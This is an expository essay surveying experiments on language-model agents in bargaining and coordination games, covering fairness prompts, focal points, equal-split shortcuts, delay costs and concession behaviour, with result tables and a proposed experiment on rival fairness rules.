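Across all games, including those that ended without a deal, the more agreeable agents earned the most. They were easy to exploit in any one deal, but they made enough deals to more than make up for it. Yadav and colleagues' fair proposers, by contrast, lost money against greedy responders through both worse terms and failed deals. An agreeable agent can accept a poor offer to secure a deal, while an agent that treats equality as a rule has a reason to refuse it.

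Noh and Chang also ran 500 games in which the agents divided 10 apples, 10 bananas and 10 crepes. The first player valued each apple at 1 dollar, each banana at 2 and each crepe at 3, while the second valued them at 3, 2 and 1. The agreement rate rose to 89.0 percent, and the advantage of disagreeable agents shrank.

In this game, if the players split every item evenly, each gets goods worth 30 dollars. If the first instead takes all the crepes, the second takes all the apples and they share the bananas, each gets goods worth 40 dollars. A prompt to divide the goods equally could therefore lead the players to agree quickly on a worse deal.

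Even with these gains available, only 66 of the 130 games that reached the sixth round ended in a deal. Noh and Chang describe the refusals as spiteful, since a player who rejects the last offer gets nothing. The agents may also have been defending a minimum share or lost track of the deadline.

Noh and Chang had no agents with a neutral personality, but the more recent *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) included a baseline. GPT-4o agents agreed in 37 percent of baseline bargaining games, and prompts for low agreeableness brought agreement close to zero. Grok-3 agents never agreed in any condition. Agents don't always reach a deal by default, then, and agreement in this game was low enough that a fairness prompt could raise it substantially. But the experiment varied personality rather than fairness, so it doesn't show whether such a prompt would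 work.

It also measured whether the agents moved from their opening offers. In another condition, the experimenters told agents to keep proposing but never to accept. These Claude Sonnet 4 agents never changed their opening offer, whereas those low in agreeableness changed theirs in 36 percent of runs. Both groups rarely or never reached a deal, so the agreement rate alone would not have shown that some of the disagreeable agents were still negotiating.

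### Fair and aggressive drivers

Fair pairs have also done better than aggressive ones in a less abstract setting. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) describes 1,080 negotiations between agents for automated and human-driven vehicles, 69.4 percent of which ended in agreement. Pairs with fairness-oriented goals generally agreed more often than two aggressive agents.

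The negotiations failed mainly when both sides escalated. Escalation occurred in every failed negotiation but in only 2.7 percent of successful ones. Constructive exchanges occurred in about half of the successful negotiations and a fifth of the failed ones. These figures don't establish what caused the outcomes, since an agent may become more confrontational because a deal already looks unlikely.

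*Sharing the Road* (2026) gives two example negotiations. In one, two fair agents started with incompatible claims and gradually reduced them until they were compatible. In the other, between aggressive agents, the automated side lowered its claim from 85 to 65 percent over five rounds while the human-driven side raised its own from 30 to 50 percent, so their claims totaled 115 percent at both the start and the end.

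One agent's concessions therefore encouraged the other to ask for more, or at least did not deter it. A rule specifying the division could have given both agents a stopping point. But these are two selected cases at different traffic densities, so they illustrate how bargaining can succeed or fail but don't show how often fairness determines the outcome.

### When agents reject an even split

Two agents that aim for a fair outcome can still fail to reach one because of how one of them speaks. Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with two GPT-4 agents dividing 10 tokens. The proposer was either respectful or dismissive, gave either a clear reason or a vague one, and offered the responder 5, 4 or 3 tokens. The setting was either collaborative or competitive. Binkyte ran each of the 24 combinations five times.

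| Offer to the responder | Respectful proposer | Dismissive proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 tokens | 20 of 20 accepted | 13 of 20 accepted |
| 4 of 10 tokens | 3 of 20 accepted | 0 of 20 accepted |
| 3 of 10 tokens | 0 of 20 accepted | 0 of 20 accepted |

The size of the offer mattered most, but rudeness led the responder to refuse seven even splits. Politeness did much less to get unequal offers accepted. The responder accepted 4 tokens only when the setting was collaborative and the proposer was respectful and clear about its reasons.

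Giving a reason could also make an offer less likely to be accepted. In the collaborative setting, the responder accepted all five even splits from a dismissive proposer who gave no proper reason, but only three of five from a dismissive proposer who gave one. In one refused offer, the proposer explained that it would handle the most complex and critical work, and the responder objected that this belittled its role. With five runs per combination, the difference could easily be chance, but the example shows how an explanation can create disagreement over a split that both sides might otherwise have accepted.

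The responder's instructions made these refusals more likely. Binkyte told it to assess the proposer's tone and justification and to decide based on perceived fairness. The printed instructions did not mention that the tokens would be lost after a refusal. A responder with money at stake and no instruction to judge tone might have accepted the even splits.

The agents in Yadav and colleagues' study could not quarrel in this way, because the proposer stated two amounts and the responder answered with one word. Under those conditions, the fair pairs agreed every time. If agents can argue for their offers in free text, a fairness prompt may need to cover how they speak as well as what they propose.

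## Focal points, unequal positions and delay between model agents

The fair pairs in the five-round ultimatum game had an easy task. The responder could see the offer before answering it, both agents valued the money equally, and an even split wasted none of it. When agents have to make claims without seeing each other's, or value the same goods differently, a prompt to split evenly may not be enough.

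### Choosing alike without talking

In the simplest test of focal points, the players' interests don't conflict. Two players see the same list of options, cannot communicate, and earn points only if they choose the same one. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave language models 28 such questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options in one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in different orders.

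Aharon and colleagues score a group by multiplying the probability that two randomly chosen members gave the same answer by the number of options. Suppose ten people choose among the five times. Six choose Saturday night, and the other four each choose a different one of the remaining times. Two randomly chosen people then have a one in three chance of matching, so the group scores 5 × 1/3, or about 1.67. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and complete agreement on one of five options gives 5. The table shows average scores when the players knew they had to match a partner.

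| Group | Amsterdam questions | Nottingham questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Three Llama models | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Two Qwen models | 1.92 | 2.14 |
| Llama models with a cultural prompt | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| Qwen models with a cultural prompt | 2.80 | 2.31 |

The cultural prompt told the model that it and its partner came from the city in question. Even without this prompt, the models did about as well as people. The paper is inconsistent about Nottingham. The text reports that people did better than models there, even within a single model family, but the table by family shows Llama ahead.

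Models from the same family matched more often than a mixture of families, and mixtures of models and people did worse. When Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with human answers, the score was 0.54 lower than that of people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. Models and people often had different focal points. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime among them.

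Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to match a partner who sees the list in a different order.

None of these questions involved dividing money, where the even split is probably a more obvious choice than any day of the week. The models also tended to choose options in the middle of a range, and an even split is the middle division. Two models in identical positions therefore have a good chance of both choosing it without a fairness prompt.

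### When each agent prefers a different match

Conflicting interests make the task harder. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 games without communication, using 13 models that each played only with copies of itself. They told each copy that the others were the same model and, in the two-player games, instructed it to maximise its own reward.

One of these games has the same structure as Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose A, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose B, those payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. In one equilibrium, each player randomises and chooses their own favourite 60 percent of the time, but they match only 48 percent of the time and average 1.2 each. Sinishaw and colleagues score a pair 0 if it does as well as the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, 1 if it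 gets the highest possible total payoff and −1 if it gets the lowest.

The two proprietary models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well. Gemini reached the highest total in five of the seven types of two-player game. Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the game with rival favourites. Some of the small open-weight models did very badly in that game. One version of Gemma 4 scored −0.88, which means its copies almost never matched, perhaps because each chose its own favourite.

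Several open-weight models failed in another way when players could earn something only by choosing different options. Three Gemma models scored below −0.5 in this game, although they did well when they had to choose the same option. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that identical reasoning helps copies of a model choose alike but gives them no way to take different roles.

The same problem arises in the demand game. If both copies make the same claim, an even split is the only division that uses the whole sum. If their positions justify a 60–40 split, one copy must work out that it should claim 60 and the other that it should claim 40. A norm for unequal positions therefore has to refer to something that distinguishes the players, such as who contributed more. "Split evenly" needs no such detail, so it is a convenient norm for copies of one model even where another norm would be better.

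Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the layout supplies that detail. In the Bargaining Table, two players each have a square on a board with disks of different values, and each player assigns every disk to one of the two squares. If both assign a disk to the same square, the player with that square gets the disk's value. If they differ, both players lose a fifth of that value. Five disks allow 32 equilibria, but assigning each disk to the nearer square is an obvious way to choose among them.

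The partners' moves came from earlier games with students, so this experiment paired a model with people rather than with another model. GPT-oss-120B and its human partner earned about 61 points between them across the ten boards, while pairs of students earned 51. A rule that always assigned disks to the nearer player earned 66 or 76 with the same students, depending on which side it played. If both players had claimed every disk, they would have lost 42 points between them.

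Prompts about social preferences made little difference. When told to maximise its own payoff, GPT-oss-120B earned 27.3 points on average and its partner 31.5. When told to maximise the joint payoff, it earned 29.1 and its partner 32.9. Even a selfish player does best by avoiding disputed disks, so the layout may have mattered more than the prompt.

### An even split that wastes value

Agents can agree on an even split that leaves both worse off than another division would, as in Noh and Chang's game with apples, bananas and crepes. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) describe two agents dividing 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, while agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 2.

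| Division | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each good split evenly | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Each agent takes the good it values more | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Each agent takes the good it values less | 100 | 100 | 200 |

All three divisions give the agents equal payoffs, so an agent that cares only about avoiding inequality would be indifferent among them. An agent that also wants more for itself would prefer 200 each, as would one that maximises the total, the smaller payoff or the product of the payoffs. The agents have no normative disagreement to resolve, so they only need to discover that their valuations differ. A prompt to split everything evenly gives them no reason to ask.

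Albayaydh and Zhao ran this task with two small Llama models, with 30 negotiations per condition. When the agents could simply chat, their successful deals captured 75.3 percent of the maximum value with one model and 76.1 percent with the other. In the example, splitting both goods evenly captures 75 percent.

The similarity suggests that the agents split evenly, but an average of 75 percent doesn't prove it. The experimenters varied the values between negotiations, and individual deals were spread around the average. In one transcript an agent took 57 units of A and 43 of B. If it preferred A and the values were those in the example, each agent would get 157, only slightly more than from an even split. The agents' instructions restricted what they could reveal about their values, which made a better trade harder to find.

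Requiring offers in a fixed format raised the larger model's average to 83.5 percent but left the smaller model's almost unchanged. Every negotiation in this format ended in a deal, but the models still lost a sixth to a quarter of the available value.

More capable models can do much better. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a job negotiation over several issues, in which both sides gain if each concedes on the issues it cares less about. Twenty-three pairs of business students captured 87.4 percent of the maximum joint gain on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents captured 96.0 percent and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80.0 percent. The Claude pairs rose to 90.3 percent when the researchers added one module that tracked the other side's preferences and another that planned each round, though neither module prescribed a fair division. In negotiations over several issues, telling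 agents to find out what the other side values may be more useful than telling them to share equally.

### Equal splits as a shortcut

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) measures how often agents choose equal splits without being prompted to. Two agents bought resources from a shared supply for their own private projects. A project might need 3 units of wood and 2 of stone and be worth 50 points. The agents exchanged up to five messages each, then placed their orders at the same time. If the orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither agent earned anything. Each game lasted four rounds.

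The agents did much better when they could exchange messages. When their goals conflicted most, pairs that could not talk captured 18 percent of the best joint reward, and their orders exceeded the supply in almost four out of five rounds. With messages, pairs captured 63 percent. Any focal points these models share were of little use when each agent had different needs that the other could not see.

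In 12.5 percent of rounds with messages, both agents ordered the same quantity of a shared resource. Yao and colleagues call this a coordination shortcut, because it is safe but ignores what the projects need. Of these equal splits, 48.8 percent had a worse result than the best joint plan.

| Model | Rounds with an equal split | Rounds with an equal split and a suboptimal result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9% | 7.3% |
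| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 4.7% |

The shortcut may be less harmful than it appears from these figures. Averaged over all pairings and levels of conflict, about 48 percent of rounds fell short of the best plan, so the rounds with equal splits were no worse than the rest. The comparison is rough because equal splits may have been more common in easier games.

When Yao and colleagues put both agents' projects in the prompts for pairs of GPT-5 mini and Qwen, suboptimal equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 percent of rounds, and the share of the best joint reward that the pairs captured rose from 79.6 to 85.3 percent. But the pairs did not find the best plan more often. Many kept repeating an early plan even when a better one was available.

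A different fairness norm, taking turns, might have helped more. Yao and colleagues designed the games so that the best plan could favour either agent, which meant the agents could have taken turns over the four rounds. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16.3 percent of the time, and the higher reward alternated throughout in only 2.2 percent of games. Taking turns lets agents be fair over time without making every round equal, much as a coin toss can make a single game fair when its outcome is unequal. An experimenter could put this rule in the prompt.

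Copies of one model had no advantage here, unlike in the matching games. When goals conflicted most, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini captured 79.8 percent of the best joint reward, compared with 63.7 percent for two Claude agents and 68.2 percent for two GPT-5 mini agents. The mixed pairs placed incompatible orders far less often, although they found the best plan slightly less often than two GPT-5 mini agents did. Similar reasoning helps when agents must guess each other's choices, but it may be less useful, or even harmful, when they can talk and need different things.

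### Fair agents in unequal positions

The driving experiment in *Sharing the Road* comes closest to testing fairness prompts in an unequal demand game. Agents for automated and human-driven vehicles claim shares of a road that has more vehicles of one kind than the other, and any unclaimed share goes to nobody. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent.

Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B. An aggressive agent's goal was to get as much road as possible, while a fair agent's goal was to reach a division "fair to both" groups. The prompt did not specify whether fair meant half the road each or shares in proportion to traffic. The table gives results for agents that also received background knowledge about traffic.

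| Pair | Agreement rate | 
|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.9% |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 54.8% |
| Only the automated side fair | 83.7% |
| Both fair | 99.3% |

Fair pairs needed 1.1 rounds on average and aggressive pairs needed 3.8, so vague fairness instructions did not produce the deadlock that rival interpretations might have caused. But only 72.6 percent of negotiations between fair agents ended in a deal that used enough of the road to count as efficient. In the remaining deals, the agents wasted road by claiming too little, just as two fair players leave money unclaimed when each expects a greedy partner. The agents took turns stating their claims, so the second could have taken whatever the first had left.

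When aggressive agents reached a deal, it was almost always efficient. But they agreed so rarely that only 31 percent of their negotiations ended in an efficient deal, less than half the rate for pairs prompted to be fair.

Fairness may not fully explain the result, because the same prompts also described the fair agents as "generally less aggressive in bargaining", which amounts to an instruction to concede regardless of what they consider fair. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving some agents only the fairness goal and others only the mild manner. The agents also lost less by failing to agree than players do in most bargaining games, because a fixed rule then divided the road in proportion to traffic. At the final round's discount, they still kept about 66 percent of the road's value, so aggressive pairs had less reason to settle than players who would otherwise get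 nothing.

Background knowledge also changed what seemed fair. When only the human-driven side was fair, removing the traffic knowledge raised the agreement rate from 54.8 to 70.4 percent. With that knowledge, the fair agent argued that human drivers need wider safety gaps and claimed more road. An agent that knows more can find better reasons for a larger share, and may sincerely believe the share is fair. People did something similar when they read evidence with their own side in mind.

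Equal positions did not help aggressive agents either. When the two groups had equal traffic, aggressive pairs agreed in only 1 of 15 negotiations, compared with 42 of 120 when traffic was unequal. Like the undergraduates who divided a dollar, they could have chosen an even split, but their instructions gave them no reason to settle for it. Two players can fail to agree on a division that is obvious to both if each hopes to get more.

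### What a high agreement rate hides

Late agreements can waste more value than leaving road unclaimed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* studies supply-chain negotiations in which a seller and a buyer bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The agents have ten rounds, and both agents' prompts include how much each side loses through delay.

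The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side updates its beliefs from the other's offers. The table compares it with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each bargaining with a copy of itself. Value is a percentage of the largest joint profit the contract could produce.

| Negotiators | Agreement rate | Average rounds | Value before delay cost | Value after delay cost |
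|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Most of the gap between the models and the benchmark came from delay. The strongest models found better contracts than the weakest but took more rounds, and the losses from the delay cancelled their advantage. Measuring only agreement would have shown little difference between these negotiators.

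The size of the loss depends on the assumed cost of delay. By round three, a side that loses 10 percent per round keeps 81 percent of its profit, while a buyer that loses 60 percent per round keeps only 16 percent. Delay costs this high would be unusual for agents that exchange offers in seconds, and the paper treats them as a stress test. The agents responded to the cost, but not enough. They settled in 2.63 rounds on average when the buyer was very impatient and in 3.39 when both sides were patient.

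The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

These agents had no fairness prompt, and adding one might not have saved much time. To split the profit evenly, the seller has to know how large it will be, but a buyer who expects high demand gains by pretending that demand will be low. The norm would work only if the seller could trust or check the buyer's report.

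The models also did not share a convention about the right division. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer received on average 40 percent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. When the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other, switching which one was the seller changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. Agents from different companies may therefore differ in whether they tend to favor the buyer or the seller, even if neither has instructions about fairness.

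Efficient deals are also much rarer than agreements in simulated commerce. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) describes 160 negotiation tasks and counts a deal as efficient if it captures at least 95 percent of the available value. Claude reached such deals 21.2 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5 percent. Both models reached deals that were efficient and also reasonably equal only a little over 8 percent of the time. The test for these deals was lenient, since a deal that captured all the available value could pass with a split as uneven as 72 to 28. Efficiency and fairness are separate in these tasks, so a prompt for one may not produce the other.

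### Conceding too readily

An agent can reach agreement quickly by giving too much away. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people, two language models and a specialised Bayesian program in a trading game. Three players held coloured chips that they valued differently and took turns offering to swap one colour for another, with nine offers in total. Players traded only with others of the same type.

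In the version with three colours, people captured 59 percent of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o captured 62 percent. Across the versions of the game, the Bayesian agents captured 74 to 80 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45 percent.

People and GPT-4o earned similar amounts but traded differently. People usually offered about one chip for each one they requested. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and some of their offers would have left them worse off. Other copies of the models accepted most of these offers. The Bayesian agents requested more chips than they offered and gained the most, even though their partners often refused.

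Refusals did little harm in this game because the players kept their chips and could try again on a later turn. In a one-shot ultimatum game, the same strategy could leave both players with nothing. Whether an agent should concede to secure a deal therefore depends on what it would lose from a refusal. The models' early concessions also used up chips that they needed for better trades later.

People tend to trade one chip for one chip, which resembles splitting two goods evenly. Such a trade looks balanced but doesn't account for how much each player values the chips. For example, one player might value red chips at 90 cents and blue ones at 20, while their partner values them at 40 and 30. If the first player gives a blue chip for a red one, they gain 70 cents and the partner loses 10, so a self-interested partner would refuse.

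The two models date from 2024 and Qian and colleagues gave them simple instructions. Newer models may concede less. The study also did not pair the language models with the Bayesian agents, so it could not measure how much a demanding agent would gain from one that concedes readily. Still, the result is a reason for caution about fairness prompts that also ask an agent to be agreeable, because such an agent could reach agreement very often while steadily losing its owner money.

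### Agents with rival fairness principles

Experiments have not yet shown whether two language models with different fairness rules would fail as badly as Stastny and colleagues' small learning agents or reach a compromise through discussion.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Two agents debate how a hospital should divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines and staff time among eight patients. The experimenters chose the cases so that no allocation would be best under every ethical theory. For example, maximising the total benefit conflicts with helping the worst-off patient.

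One agent receives documents that describe one of six theories, including utilitarianism, egalitarianism and John Rawls's theory of justice. The other agent either has no assigned theory or has instructions to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater medical need. Over three rounds, each agent proposes an allocation and defends it.

Chaki and colleagues report that the agent with a theory moderated its biased partner's proposals without fully converting it. The final joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. Agents did not consistently choose the allocation that their assigned theory favoured, so an experimenter can't assume that an agent told to follow a principle bargains by it.

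But only one agent had a fairness principle, so the debate was between a principle and either a bias or a model's defaults. The agents also had nothing of their own to lose, since they were dividing resources among patients and failure to agree did not reduce anyone's payoff. The experiment shows that argument can change an allocation, but it can't show whether rival principles cause deadlock or delay.

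No published experiment seems to give two language models different fairness rules in an unequal game where disagreement costs them something. The 60 chips from the human experiments, worth 1 cent each to one agent and 2 cents each to the other, would be enough for a simple version. Each agent can follow a rule of equal chips or one of equal money. If both make their claims at the same time, the rules predict four results:

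| Rule for the 1-cent agent | Rule for the 2-cent agent | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chips | Equal chips | 30 and 30 | An exact division |
| Equal money | Equal money | 40 and 20 | An exact division |
| Equal money | Equal chips | 40 and 30 | 10 chips too many, so neither gets anything |
| Equal chips | Equal money | 30 and 20 | 10 chips unclaimed |

The two mixed pairings use the same rules but assign them differently. The agents together claim more than the available money when each has the rule that favours itself, and they leave some unclaimed when each has the rule that favours the other. Researchers who tested only one of these pairings could easily mistake its result for a general effect of disagreement about fairness.

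The experimenter would first need to check that each agent can calculate its claim and follows its rule when it plays alone. The pairs with different rules could then play the same game with and without messages, and with a sum that shrinks after each failed round. Only some agents should know the other's rule, because people reached deadlock more often when they were unsure what their opponent knew. Comparing these pairs with pairs given no fairness rule, and with pairs told only to "be fair", would show whether an exact rule helps or just gives each agent a position to defend.

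Using different models on the two sides would make the test more like real negotiations, where neither owner controls the other's agent. The experimenter would have to record the final deals, any unclaimed chips, and the round in which the agents agreed.
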